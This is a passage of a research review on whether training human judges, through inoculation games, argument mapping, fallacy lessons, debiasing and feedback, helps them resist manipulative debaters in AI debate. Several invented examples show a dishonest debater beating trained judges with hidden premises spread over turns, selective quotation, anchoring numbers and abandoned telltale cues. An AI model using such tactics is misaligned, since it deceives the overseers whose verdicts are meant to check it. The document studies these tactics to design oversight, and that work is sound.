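Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data from five articles about Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19 that takes about five minutes. They wanted to separate discernment from response bias without relying on the bell-shaped distributions that d′ assumes. They treated each rating on a scale from 1 to 7 in turn as the threshold for calling an item true, and calculated the share of true items and the share of false items that a person would accept at that threshold. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve. The area under it, or AUC, is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always rates true items above false ones.

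If every true item a person rated is paired with every false one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the true item got the higher rating, with ties counting as half. It therefore estimates how often that person would pick the true item if shown the two together, which makes it useful for debate.

They measured response bias on a scale from −1 (accepting everything) to 1 (rejecting everything). The table gives their results for the four experiments that had both a game and a control group and used the same items before and after. The experiments come from Basol and colleagues' 2020 study, a 2021 study of long-term effects by Maertens and colleagues, and Basol and colleagues' 2021 study of Go Viral!.

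| Experiment | Group | AUC, before and after | Response bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basol and colleagues, 2020 | Bad News | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| | Tetris | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Maertens and colleagues, 2021, first experiment | Bad News | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| | Tetris | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| Maertens and colleagues, 2021, second experiment | Bad News | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
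| | Tetris | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.01, 0.03 |
| Basol and colleagues, 2021, second study | Go Viral! | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| | Control | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

In all four experiments, players became clearly more inclined to reject items, whether true or false. Their AUC barely changed, rising significantly only in the Go Viral! study, where it also rose in the control group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games make players more distrustful and may do harm, since someone who stops believing accurate reports about vaccines may be worse off than someone who believes a silly rumour.

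The first evaluation of Bad News seemed to contradict them, because AUC had risen from 0.88 to 0.91. But its two true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that the United Kingdom would leave the European Union. People had heard both many times and rated them 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game. The false items were obscure inventions, such as a report that a pay dispute would delay the new season of *Game of Thrones*. A general increase in suspicion could lower trust in that report but not in the Brexit item. When Basol and colleagues used true tweets about as obscure as the false ones, such as one about the Super Bowl's television ratings, the improvement disappeared.

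A dishonest debater who can steer the debate would prefer obscure claims to famous ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham read the data as showing that obscure claims are the ones on which players became more distrustful without becoming more accurate.

Other researchers have since tested the game. Graham and colleagues, in *Mixed News About the Bad News Game*, studied 353 Canadian undergraduates, who became more distrustful but no more discerning. Iyengar and colleagues found a much larger benefit among 1,002 people in India, whose discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations in the reanalysis. But everyone rated the same set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and gave half of them the sets in reverse order. Discernment did not improve (d = 0.04), and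 this time distrust did not increase significantly either.

### The inoculation researchers' reply

Van der Linden and his colleagues answered the criticism with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) used signal detection theory, as their critics had, to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos consistently improved discernment without making people more distrustful or more credulous overall.

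In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter essay on the dispute, Stafford finds the new analysis impressive and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation is effective. His one reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, so if they share a flaw, adding more experiments like them would not correct it. For example, he suggests, their misinformation might carry clear but unrealistic signs of being false, so that participants learn to spot something they would rarely meet elsewhere. He also mentions an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, in which treatment made people more sceptical but not more discerning.

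The two sides may disagree less about discernment than their conclusions suggest. In each of the four experiments in the table above, the players' AUC rose one to three points more than the control group's. None of these groups was large, and Seabrooke and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not have detected a very small effect. A true gain of about two points could easily go undetected in studies of this size and still show up clearly in a pool of 37,000 people. With a gain of that size, a trained person would pick the true item in about two more pairs out of every hundred.

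The findings on response bias are harder to reconcile, because one analysis found a marked shift towards distrust after playing the games and the other found none. The disagreement may come from which experiments each analysis included and how comparable the true and false items were. A new trial by an independent group could settle more than another reanalysis if its true and false items were equally obscure and it had enough participants to detect a gain of two points.

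Stafford's worry about unrealistic signs is more serious in debate than in the news. Many writers of false headlines never learn who stopped believing them, so their habits may last for years, but a debater in training would soon drop any sign the judge had learned to recognise.

### Twenty messages in a row

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that resembles a debate in that participants faced a series of misleading messages. The researchers randomly assigned 6,816 people to eight groups. Six groups read a short inoculation and then 20 real tweets that attacked climate science or climate policy. A seventh group read only the tweets, and the eighth read neither.

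Every inoculation began with the same warning that politically motivated groups try to mislead the public. The rest of the text differed from group to group:

- how far climate scientists agree;
- why climate scientists deserve trust;
- the costs of climate action as well as its benefits;
- the moral reasons for acting;
- a reminder to ask whether each message is accurate;
- the pleasures of a greener life.

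Compared with people who had read nothing, those who read the tweets unprepared felt less favourable towards climate action (by 0.33 standard deviations), believed less firmly that climate change is real (0.19), and were worse at telling true climate statements from false ones (0.14). They also did less work on a task that paid for planting trees.

The inoculations gave almost no protection against this, although five of the six made people more motivated to resist persuasion, so the warning seems to have had its intended effect. After 20 tweets, any effect of the texts on people's feelings about climate action was smaller than 0.20. Matching the subject of the inoculation to the subject of the tweet did not help either. After the first tweet alone, the unprepared readers had already become less favourable, while the views of all six inoculated groups had stayed about where they were. Spampatti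 and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they conclude from it that if protection wears off after a single message, people would need a booster almost at once. A judge who hears a debater speak several times would be in the same position.

The reminder about accuracy was a partial exception. People who had read it were later better at telling true statements from false ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, and no group became more inclined to call everything false. The reminder prompted readers to ask themselves how accurately a message describes the state of climate science, without refuting any particular claim or describing any technique. In principle, that general habit could help against arguments the trainer has not foreseen. However, this was only one success out of six, and the improvement was confined to false statements that argued for delaying climate action, the kind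 the warning had described. Readers got no better at recognising false statements that exaggerated the danger.

Spampatti and colleagues acknowledge that their inoculations were plain texts that people read passively, all in English, and that their sample was too small to detect very small effects. When they published the 20 tweets, they scrambled the numbering so that campaigners could not look up which ones had persuaded people best. Debate differs from these trials in this respect, because a debater that trains on a judge's verdicts gets that information after every round.

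### Choosing between two sides

A debate judge cannot reject both sides, which makes general distrust useless. Suppose the judge gives each side a score for how convincing it seems and picks the higher one. If training makes the judge take the same amount off every score, the difference remains as it was:

(A − k) − (B − k) = A − B

The same side wins for any value of k, so the shift in response bias that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found would not have corrected any verdicts if it had occurred in debate judges. The change in AUC would have carried over to verdicts, because AUC measures how often a person ranks the true item of a pair above the false one.

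Distrusting both debaters equally can still change a verdict if the judge has an opinion beforehand. Suppose the judge leans towards Bali by one point, and Alice's case for Alaska is 1.5 points stronger than Bob's reply, so Alice wins. If training teaches the judge to give all arguments half their former weight, Alice's advantage shrinks to 0.75 points and Bali wins. The judge now relies more on prejudice, which is an improvement only if both debaters are unreliable and the judge knows the subject well.

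Distrust aimed only at manipulation can help, depending on how the judge applies it. In this invented example, only one side in each debate uses a manipulative technique. Without the technique's influence, the judge's discernment is d′ = 0.5, which gives the right verdict in 63.8% of debates. An untrained judge adds half a point to the score of whoever uses the technique. After training, the judge might distrust both sides more but still fall for the technique, ignore the technique, or take half a point off the score of whoever uses it. The columns show how often the judge is right, depending on how often the manipulator is wrong.

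| Judge | Manipulator wrong in 20% of debates | In 50% | In 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.8% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Distrusts both sides more | 70.8% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Ignores the technique | 63.8% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Penalises the technique | 55.2% | 63.0% | 70.8% |

When liars are the main users of the technique, as in the last column, the judge who penalises it does best. An experimenter who tested all four judges on typical misinformation would therefore recommend training judges to penalise the technique. But liars can stop using it once it makes them lose debates. If honest debaters keep using it, perhaps because they naturally describe things vividly, the situation moves towards the first column, where the same judge does worst. The judge who ignores the technique never reaches 70.8%, but also never falls below 63.8%, whoever uses it.

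Technique inoculation probably pushes people towards penalising manipulative techniques, since it presents them as signs of misinformation. This may be sensible for news, if false stories use the techniques more often than true ones. Debate judges would have to learn the harder skill of noticing emotional language, setting it aside and asking whether the underlying claim is true. Trainers could test for this by giving the same technique to the correct side in half of the test debates and to the incorrect side in the other half, as Liu and colleagues did with their detective stories. Judges who had only learned to penalise the technique would become more accurate when the incorrect side used it, but less accurate when the correct side did.

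## Trials of teaching people to evaluate arguments

Teaching people to evaluate arguments gives them a standard they can apply to any argument, even one unlike any in the lessons. If this works, it should suit debate judges better than a list of manipulative techniques, because a debater always has to give some reason for its answer.

People can learn to reason better in an hour or a term, and part of the improvement can last for months. Researchers know much less about how well the training works against manipulation. All the trials below used test material fixed in advance, and nobody rewrote it to fool people who had taken the training.

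### Critical-thinking courses

Critical-thinking courses teach students to analyse a claim, weigh the evidence for it and explain how they reached their judgement. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) pooled 341 results from studies that had a comparison group and used standardised tests. The average gain was 0.30 standard deviations, which puts the average trained student ahead of about 62% of untrained ones. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all had positive effects.

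Studies with weaker designs found larger gains. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary for teachers, lists the averages from an early stage of the analysis. The average gain was 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after a course, 0.33 in those with a comparison group but no random assignment, and 0.30 in randomised experiments. Some of the students in the single-group studies would probably have improved without the course. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), another meta-analysis, reports that critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education, but that efforts to teach it across a whole curriculum did not necessarily add anything in the long run.

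An advantage of a standardised test is that the teacher did not write it to match the lessons. But an average over many such tests cannot show whether students also came to reject sound arguments more often.

### Argument mapping

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) tested a version of argument mapping in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. Students draw a tree with the conclusion at the top and each claim in its own box. A green bracket marked "because" joins reasons to the claim they support, and a red one marked "however" joins objections to the claim they attack. Two claims share a bracket if the argument needs both. If the argument depends on an unstated claim, the student adds it in a box with a dashed border.

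Cullen and colleagues taught this method to 105 first-year students at Princeton University in a 12-week seminar, which they ran seven times. The students spent at least ten hours a week mapping passages from professional philosophy papers. Each week they received individual comments on mistakes such as drawing two claims that depend on each other as separate reasons. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, most of whom had wanted a place in the seminar but not got one.

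Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time and the others about 0.5 more, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. But the seminar students had started about 1.5 questions behind, and students with low first scores tended to improve more. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues estimated the advantage at 1.5 questions. In one semester they also compared the two groups' essays on the same readings. A grader who did not know which students wrote which essays found that the seminar students understood the arguments better and presented them more accurately.

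The LSAT passages and questions were very different from the seminar's philosophy texts, so the students had applied a skill to new material. Each question has one right answer among several options, which a student cannot find by distrusting everything. This makes the gain more relevant to debate than lower ratings of false headlines, which distrust alone could produce.

Cullen and colleagues could not assign students at random, and they did not give anyone equally intensive training without diagrams, so the gain might come from the long hours and personal feedback rather than the diagrams. Earlier mapping studies had found large gains on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, but students who took both that test and the LSAT gained only a third as much on the LSAT. Cullen and colleagues consider the California test unreliable, partly because its two versions share some questions.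 They suspect that their students did better because they worked on real texts and received detailed feedback.

### Lessons on informal fallacies

A formal fallacy fails because of its logical structure. An informal fallacy fails because its content does not give the conclusion enough support, and this kind is more common in politics and advertising. Hruschka and Appel (2023), in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, taught 58 German undergraduates about five of them in a half-hour online lesson:

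- a straw man, which distorts an opponent's argument to make it easier to attack;
- a complex question, which nobody can answer without accepting a hidden assumption;
- begging the question, where the reasons already assume the conclusion;
- a false cause, which treats a correlation as proof of causation;
- a slippery slope, a chain of consequences in which one step does not follow from another.

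For each fallacy, the students learned two or three questions to ask. Hruschka and Appel give the example of a 2015 speech in which Donald Trump argued against a Ford plant in Mexico, saying that people would drive the cars over the border illegally and probably end up stealing them. The student would ask what evidence there is that building the plant would lead to the thefts. An argument from consequences can be good if someone can supply that evidence, so the student has to look for it before calling the argument a fallacy.

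Another 58 students took a lesson of similar length on fake news. About a week later, both groups judged 12 fallacious arguments and explained what was wrong with them. The fallacy group scored 1.07 standard deviations higher, a large effect. But the second session opened with four practice questions on the earlier lesson, with feedback, so the scores don't reflect memory alone. The task also closely resembled the lesson, presenting separate arguments and asking whether each was fallacious.

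A student could have raised part of this score just by being more suspicious of every argument. The three sound arguments that Hruschka and Appel included were fillers and did not count, so anyone who called all 15 arguments fallacious would have got full marks for spotting fallacies, though not for explaining them.

The fallacy lesson gave no advantage when the two groups rated the accuracy of six real and six fake news stories. On a scale where 1 is perfect discernment and 0 is none, the fallacy group scored 0.16 and the fake-news group 0.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fallacy group rated both real and fake stories as somewhat more accurate than the fake-news group did, so the fallacy lesson seems to have caused less distrust. The trial had no untreated group, so it is unknown whether the fallacy lesson caused any distrust at all.

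Hruschka and Appel argue that the lesson did improve discernment indirectly, because it made students better at assessing fallacies, and students who were better at this were also better at telling real news from fake. However, the experiment randomised the lessons and not the skill, so the two abilities may be correlated because bright, careful students do well on both tasks, not because one ability causes the other. Encouragingly, students who were good with fallacies gave real news higher ratings but did not give fake news significantly lower ones, so their advantage did not come from rejecting more stories.

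The psychologist Robert Ricco created the fallacy test. In a later review, *Argumentative Reasoning*, Ricco (2025) describes compelling evidence that people who argue well, whether through training or natural development, also learn more deeply and write better. These results are worthwhile for students, but they may not carry over to debate judges, because textbooks, unlike some debate arguments, aren't written to mislead.

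### A false dilemma in three turns

In an invented example, a dishonest debater tries to get past a reader who has taken a lesson on fallacies. The debate is about whether a town should replace an old bridge. The debater says, "Either we replace the bridge this year or we close it for good." The reader recognises a false dilemma, asks whether there are other options, and thinks of repairing the bridge, so the debater loses.

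In the next debate, it spreads the same argument over three turns. It first reports that engineers found the bridge unsafe for lorries in its present condition. It then explains that closing the bridge would send every lorry past a primary school. Finally, it points out that a new bridge would solve both problems, and that the county will pay half the cost if the town orders one this year. All of this is true, so the reader checks each turn, finds nothing wrong and decides that the town should replace the bridge.

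The reader assumed that there were only two options, which the debater never claimed, because nobody had mentioned repairs. Her lesson had taught her to examine an argument she was shown, but no single turn of the debate contained this one.

Argument mapping might have helped. To map the whole case, she would have had to put "the town should replace the bridge" at the top and ask what the three turns must assume to support it. She would have written the missing premise, that no other option would work, in a dashed box, and could then have easily questioned it. Cullen and colleagues' students practised this step, but on texts by philosophers who had no reason to hide a premise from them.

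If the engineers had already ruled out repairs, the same three turns would form a sound argument. The two versions differ in a fact about the bridge that a reader can't learn from the wording or structure. A fair test of the reader's training would therefore include both versions and let the opponent ask about repairs.

### Health claims in school

Informed Health Choices, an international research project, teaches children to assess claims about medical treatments. A pupil might learn that a neighbour's recovery after taking a herb does not show that the herb cured him. The lessons cover what evidence a claim needs, whether the claim is true or false.

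The project's first large trial took place in Ugandan primary schools. Its protocol, *Does the use of the Informed Healthcare Choices (IHC) primary school resources*, describes a plan to recruit 120 schools and randomly assign them to the new lessons or the normal curriculum. Pupils in the first group would get a textbook and nine 80-minute lessons on 12 key concepts, taught by their own teachers. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up after one year. The project has since run secondary school trials with similar follow-ups.

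One trial, *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*, covers 84 schools in Rwanda. One class in each school assigned to training had ten 40-minute lessons. A year later, 50.5% of the trained students who took an 18-question test answered at least half the questions correctly, compared with 19.5% of the others. This is a large difference after a year, and random assignment makes it hard to explain by anything except the lessons. However, about a fifth of the trained students and a quarter of the others did not take the test, and nearly half of the trained students who did take it still got most of the questions wrong.

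According to *Piloting the informed health choices resources in Barcelona primary schools*, the same working group wrote the list of key concepts, the teaching materials and the bank of test questions. Such a test is a reasonable way to find out whether pupils learned the concepts, but it does not show how they would handle a misleading health claim that the list does not cover, or a dispute about something other than health. A pass rate also does not show whether some pupils became too suspicious of reliable claims.

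The trial suggests that ordinary teachers can teach whole classes a few principles of evidence, and that many students can still use them a year later. Debate judges would need such principles for every subject they might have to rule on.

### Debiasing games and videos

Some errors come from the reader's own habits of thought. Someone with confirmation bias, for example, looks for evidence that supports what they already believe and overlooks evidence against it. Debiasing training teaches people how such biases work and how to counter them.

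*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two forms of this training. The research agency of the US intelligence services had funded both. A 30-minute video defined three biases, showed actors committing them and suggested remedies, such as considering other explanations. A detective game of about an hour taught the same material, but also drew players into biased decisions, told them how biased they had been and gave them practice problems. The researchers assigned people to the game or the video at random, and ran a second experiment with three other biases. In all, 481 people completed the training and 388 took a later test.

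They measured bias with sets of problems, and also tested whether people could recognise examples of each bias and tell the biases apart.

| | First experiment: game | First experiment: video | Second experiment: game | Second experiment: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in bias, same day | 46% | 19% | 32% | 26% |
| Reduction in bias after 8 weeks (first) or 12 weeks (second) | 35% | 20% | 24% | 19% |
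| Recognition score before training (out of 100) | 36 | 35 | 36 | 39 |
| Recognition score, same day | 59 | 69 | 63 | 74 |
| Recognition score at follow-up | 48 | 51 | 51 | 52 |

In both experiments, the video taught people to recognise biases better when they were tested the same day, but the game reduced their biases more. An examiner who chose a course for debate judges by testing whether they could name errors would have picked the video. Any test that asks people to spot and label fallacies has the same problem, because a judge may be able to name an error and still make it.

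Morewedge and colleagues also measured confirmation bias with six kinds of problem, only three of which the game taught. Two months later, players had improved by 0.24 standard deviations on the taught kinds and by 0.65 on the others, so they had learned more than a set of answers. The experiments had no untrained group, though, so part of the improvement might come from taking similar tests more than once. This does not affect the comparison between game and video, but the game took twice as long, so its advantage may not come only from feedback.

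Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the first game improved a decision that people did not know was a test. Business students at HEC Paris signed up for a session with the game. Some before their session and others after it, they solved a case in one of their normal classes about a racing team deciding whether to race or withdraw. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The potential winnings favour racing, but a student who compares two graphs will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

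Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained ones. The improvement did not fade significantly over about seven weeks. Students had picked their own training dates, so the more careful ones might have trained first. To check this, Sellier and colleagues looked only at students who trained within three days of the case, before or after. The gap was larger in this group, where 72.7% of the untrained students and 48.0% of the trained ones chose to race.

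This is good evidence that the training worked on an unfamiliar problem and without a reminder. But because withdrawing was always the right answer, students would also have done better if they had simply become more cautious or more inclined to reject the obvious choice. The trained students were in fact less confident in whatever they chose. Sellier and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning, because the students' written explanations showed less one-sided use of the evidence. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have tested this more directly.

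Even after training, nearly six in ten students got the case wrong, although nobody had adapted it to defeat the training.

### Jurors and trial judges

Courts face a similar problem when they tell jurors how to treat weak testimony. A warning that eyewitnesses are often mistaken might help jurors tell poor identifications from good ones, or it might make them doubt every witness. Suppose that, without the warning, 60% of mock jurors convict when the witness had a clear view and 40% convict when the view was poor. If the warning changes these figures to 60% and 25%, jurors have become more sensitive to the quality of the testimony, but if it changes them to 45% and 25%, they have only become more sceptical. A researcher who tested only the witness with the poor view would see the same 15-point drop in both cases, so an experiment has to vary the quality of the testimony as well as the warning.

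Trial judges are a useful comparison for debate judges because they have legal training and rule on arguments for a living. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave 252 Florida judges three short puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think it costs 10. On average, the judges solved 1.23 of the three puzzles, about as many as students at good universities, and judges with more years on the bench did no better. Judges who answered 10 cents thought that 91% of their colleagues would solve the bat puzzle, while those who solved it thought 65% would.

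Guthrie and colleagues had found similar errors in legal cases. In one experiment, judges decided how much to award a man who had lost an arm in a road accident. When they read that his lawyer had demanded $10 million at an earlier settlement conference, their average award rose from $808,000 to $2.21 million. In another, some judges first had to rule on a claim that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for the court to hear it. All but two rejected the claim, but the judges who had considered it awarded about 30% less than those who had not. A debater could use this effect by mentioning an extreme number that it expects the judge to reject.

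Statistics caused trouble too. In a case about a worker's negligence, a barrel had fallen on a passer-by. Workers secured one barrel in 1,000 badly, and 90% of those broke loose, compared with 1% of the barrels they had secured properly. The chance that negligence caused the fall is

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8.3%

About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose 76 to 100%. They still did better than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem. Arguments like the barrel case are attractive to a debater because every figure is true and the only mistake is in the judge's reasoning.

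The judges also tended to think that whatever had happened was predictable. Of those who read that an appeal court had upheld a penalty, 81.5% said they would have expected it to, compared with 27.8% of those who read that the court had cancelled it. But they resisted this hindsight bias when deciding whether a police officer had sufficient grounds to search a car. In one group, 23.9% would have approved the search in advance. In another group, told that the officer had found drugs and a murder weapon, 27.7% accepted the search, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

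Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed law on searches made the judges slow down and work through the rules. If they are right, a debate judge might benefit from answering a fixed set of questions before each verdict, such as what a speaker left out and whether a figure is relevant to the case. The researchers recommend checklists, more time, written opinions and training with feedback for courts, but their experiments did not compare judges with and without this help.

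## Studies of practice with feedback

The longest-serving Florida judges solved the puzzles no better than their newer colleagues. Experience may teach judges little if nobody tells them which rulings were wrong. In feedback training, judges learn after every case whether they ruled correctly.

### What people can learn from feedback

A judge can learn from feedback which cues predict that a debater is right. Suppose she tends to believe whichever debater sounds more confident. If that debater turns out to be wrong in about half of 50 practice debates, she has good reason to stop relying on confidence, even if nobody has mentioned it to her.

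*Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) reviews what makes inductive learning work. When two categories look alike, people learn more from seeing examples of both mixed together than from seeing one category at a time, because mixing makes the differences easier to see. Immediate feedback also keeps people from remembering wrong answers as correct.

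People can learn patterns they cannot describe. In experiments on implicit learning, participants study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then sort new strings correctly about 65% of the time without being able to state the rules. If a debate judge learns a cue this way, neither she nor her trainer can easily check whether it is sensible.

Feedback can also show a judge how far to trust her confidence. If she is right in only 70 of the 100 debates where she felt 90% sure, she should lower her estimates. A record of her verdicts can also reveal errors she would never notice in a single case. For example, she might be right in 90% of the debates where the first speaker is wrong but only 50% of those where the second speaker is wrong, which suggests that she favours whoever spoke last.

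Practice with feedback depends on cases with known answers. If the people who supply the answers share the judge's bias, the feedback will reinforce it. The judge also learns only from the cues in those cases, which may mean something different in the debates she judges later.

### Illustration: precise quotations

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge watches debates about documents that the debaters can quote but she cannot read. In the practice debates, honest debaters quote precisely 80% of the time and dishonest ones, who have less to quote, 20% of the time. Before practice, the judge is right in 60% of debates. She learns from feedback that when only one debater quotes precisely, she should side with that debater. If both or neither quote precisely, she decides as she did before.

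In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of debates, only the honest debater quotes precisely, and the judge gets all of these right. In another 4%, only the dishonest debater quotes precisely, and the judge gets these wrong. The judge is right in 60% of the remaining 32%, so her accuracy is 64% + 0.6 × 32% = 83.2%.

The dishonest debater now learns to quote selectively. In a debate about whether a ship's captain believed his ship was overloaded, the debater quotes the log for 3 May: "The mate says we are overloaded." The words and the date are correct, but the debater leaves out the next sentence: "I checked the marks myself, and he is mistaken."

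| | Honest debater quotes precisely | Dishonest debater quotes precisely | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| After practice, same debaters | 80% | 20% | 83.2% |
| After practice, dishonest debater always quotes | 80% | 100% | 48% |

Once the dishonest debater always quotes precisely, the cue never points to the honest side, and in 20% of debates it points to the liar. The trained judge is now less accurate than before practice. An untrained judge who ignored quotations would still be right 60% of the time. Practice cases with selective quotations would have taught the judge to check the sentence after a quotation, but only if the trainer had thought to include them.

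### Practice at detecting lies

Psychologists have tested feedback most directly in research on lie detection, where participants judge recorded or transcribed statements that the researchers know to be true or false. People without training are right about 54% of the time. They believe most of what they hear, so they recognise about 61% of true statements but only 48% of lies.

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies that compared trained and untrained people. Averaged across all kinds of training, accuracy improved by 0.33 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis by Driskell (2012) found an improvement of 0.50 from 16 published studies. Hauch and colleagues found 13 studies that Driskell had left out, with an average effect of only 0.08. They also object that Driskell counted some control groups more than once and did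 not analyse lies and truths separately.

Only 11 of the 30 studies reported separate results for lies and truths. The effects, in standard deviations, depended on what the training told people to look for:

| Training | Studies | Accuracy on lies | Accuracy on truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies with separate results | 11 | +0.42 | +0.06 |
| Signs of lying | 6 | +0.55 | −0.05 |
| Signs of truth | 4 | +0.25 | +0.78 |

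On average, people became better at recognising lies without becoming significantly worse at recognising truths. Greater suspicion alone could not produce that result, because it would have lowered accuracy on truths. But the results for truths, which averaged 0.06, varied widely. Six of the 11 studies found significant gains and three found significant losses, so some courses made people reject more true statements.

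Response bias probably explains part of the pattern in the table. Hauch and colleagues describe experiments in which Masip and others taught people cues unrelated to honesty. People taught false signs of lying called more statements lies, and those taught false signs of truth called more statements true. Most of the training studies published too little data for Hauch and colleagues to measure such shifts.

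Feedback without instruction did little. Its effect on accuracy across four studies was 0.19, which fell to a non-significant 0.06 when one unusually successful study was excluded. Teaching people to examine what a speaker says, such as how detailed and coherent an account is, had an effect of 0.65. Hauch and colleagues think feedback did so little because it told people only whether they were right, not which signs they should have used. Teaching people to read faces is not a reliable substitute. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a course on fleeting facial expressions, a sham course or no course. Those who took the real course were no better at detecting lies.

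Feedback had a much larger effect in one small experiment. In *Producing deception detection expertise*, Blair, Levine and Vasquez (2015) showed 19 graduate students six sets of videos over eight weeks. In the first five sets, people said whether they had cheated on an exam. After each video, the students judged whether the speaker was truthful and then learned the answer. Their accuracy rose from about 69% to about 89%. In the sixth set, people said whether they had committed a mock robbery, and accuracy fell to 46%.

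The students had evidently learned something about how people talk about cheating on that exam. It probably helped that every speaker was in the same situation. The 46% is harder to interpret because all the students had the same practice, so there is no untrained group to show how hard the robbery videos were. The practice may have misled the students about robberies, or it may have stopped helping. Either way, a trainer who had tested them only on more exam videos would have concluded that they were experts.

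The new kind of lie in the sixth set removed the gain, even though the speakers had not tried to exploit what the students had learned. Blair and colleagues add that police officers usually get incomplete or inaccurate feedback, so even the initial gain may be hard to reproduce at work.

### Feedback on true and false headlines

The inoculation game Bad News made players more distrustful in several earlier experiments. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback could correct this. In the first experiment, 191 people rated nine false and three true tweets, played the game, and then rated 12 new tweets. A random half received feedback on each new tweet. A week later, everyone rated the original 12 again, without feedback.

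Compared with people who had only played the game, the feedback group lowered its ratings of the false tweets by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised its ratings of the true ones by 1.03. General distrust would have lowered both. However, people received praise only for ratings near the end of the scale, so they may have learned to give more extreme ratings. That would widen the gap between ratings of true and false tweets without making people better at telling them apart.

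In a second experiment, with just over 300 people in Britain, Leder and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback with the game alone. One group learned only whether each rating was right or wrong. Another also had to name the manipulation technique and could read about it again. A third group saw the ideal rating, which was always 1 or 7. These were the effects a week later, in standard deviations:

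| Feedback after the game | Ratings of false tweets | Ratings of true tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, plus the technique | −0.21 | +0.41 |
| Right or wrong, plus the ideal rating | −0.71 | +0.74 |

Extreme ratings seem to have inflated the effects, since the group that saw the ideal ratings changed most. But the first group improved on both kinds of tweet without seeing the ideal ratings, so extreme ratings probably do not explain the whole gain.

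Leder and colleagues then added shorter exercises to the public versions of Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. Without feedback, players of both games lost trust in true items as well as false ones. With feedback, discernment improved, mainly because players recognised true items better, and a signal detection analysis confirmed the gain. The exercise included true headlines, and Harmony Square players who rejected one saw a warning that "sometimes a headline is just a headline". These comparisons were not randomised, because the researchers switched the exercise on in some weeks and off in others. They still suggest that training for judges should include many cases where suspicion is a mistake.

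Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues also tested practice with feedback. They randomly assigned 282 people to practise on a mixture of true and fake headlines, to do this practice as a game, to play Bad News, or to do nothing. Everyone then rated new headlines. Discernment did not differ significantly between the groups, and a Bayesian analysis gave very strong evidence of no effect.

The choice of tweets and headlines may explain the different results. In Leder and colleagues' first two experiments, the false tweets in both the practice and the test used the six techniques that the game had just taught. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues collected headlines from many internet sources without deciding beforehand what the fake ones should have in common. If no feature reliably marked those headlines as fake, participants could learn little from the feedback. The results may also differ because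 Leder and colleagues' participants had played the game first, or because of problems that Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues mention in their training and think are correctable.

A debate judge's situation is probably closer to that of the people who rated the headlines from the internet, because a debater would learn during training to drop any telltale sign of manipulation.

### Verdicts and explanations

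A judge who is told only that her verdict was wrong has to work out why. After misjudging the debate about the ship's log, she might conclude that she should ask for the sentences around a quotation. But she might instead conclude that exact quotations are a sign of deception, and penalise the next honest debater who uses one. An explanation that quotes the missing sentence makes the useful lesson much easier to find.

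Leder and colleagues had similar reasons to expect explanations to help, but found the reverse. People who learned only whether they were right became significantly more sceptical of false tweets than people who also worked on the techniques (by 0.31 standard deviations), while the two groups improved about equally on true tweets. At the end, the researchers asked everyone to name the technique in four false tweets. The group that had practised this got the most right, but the differences between groups were not significant.

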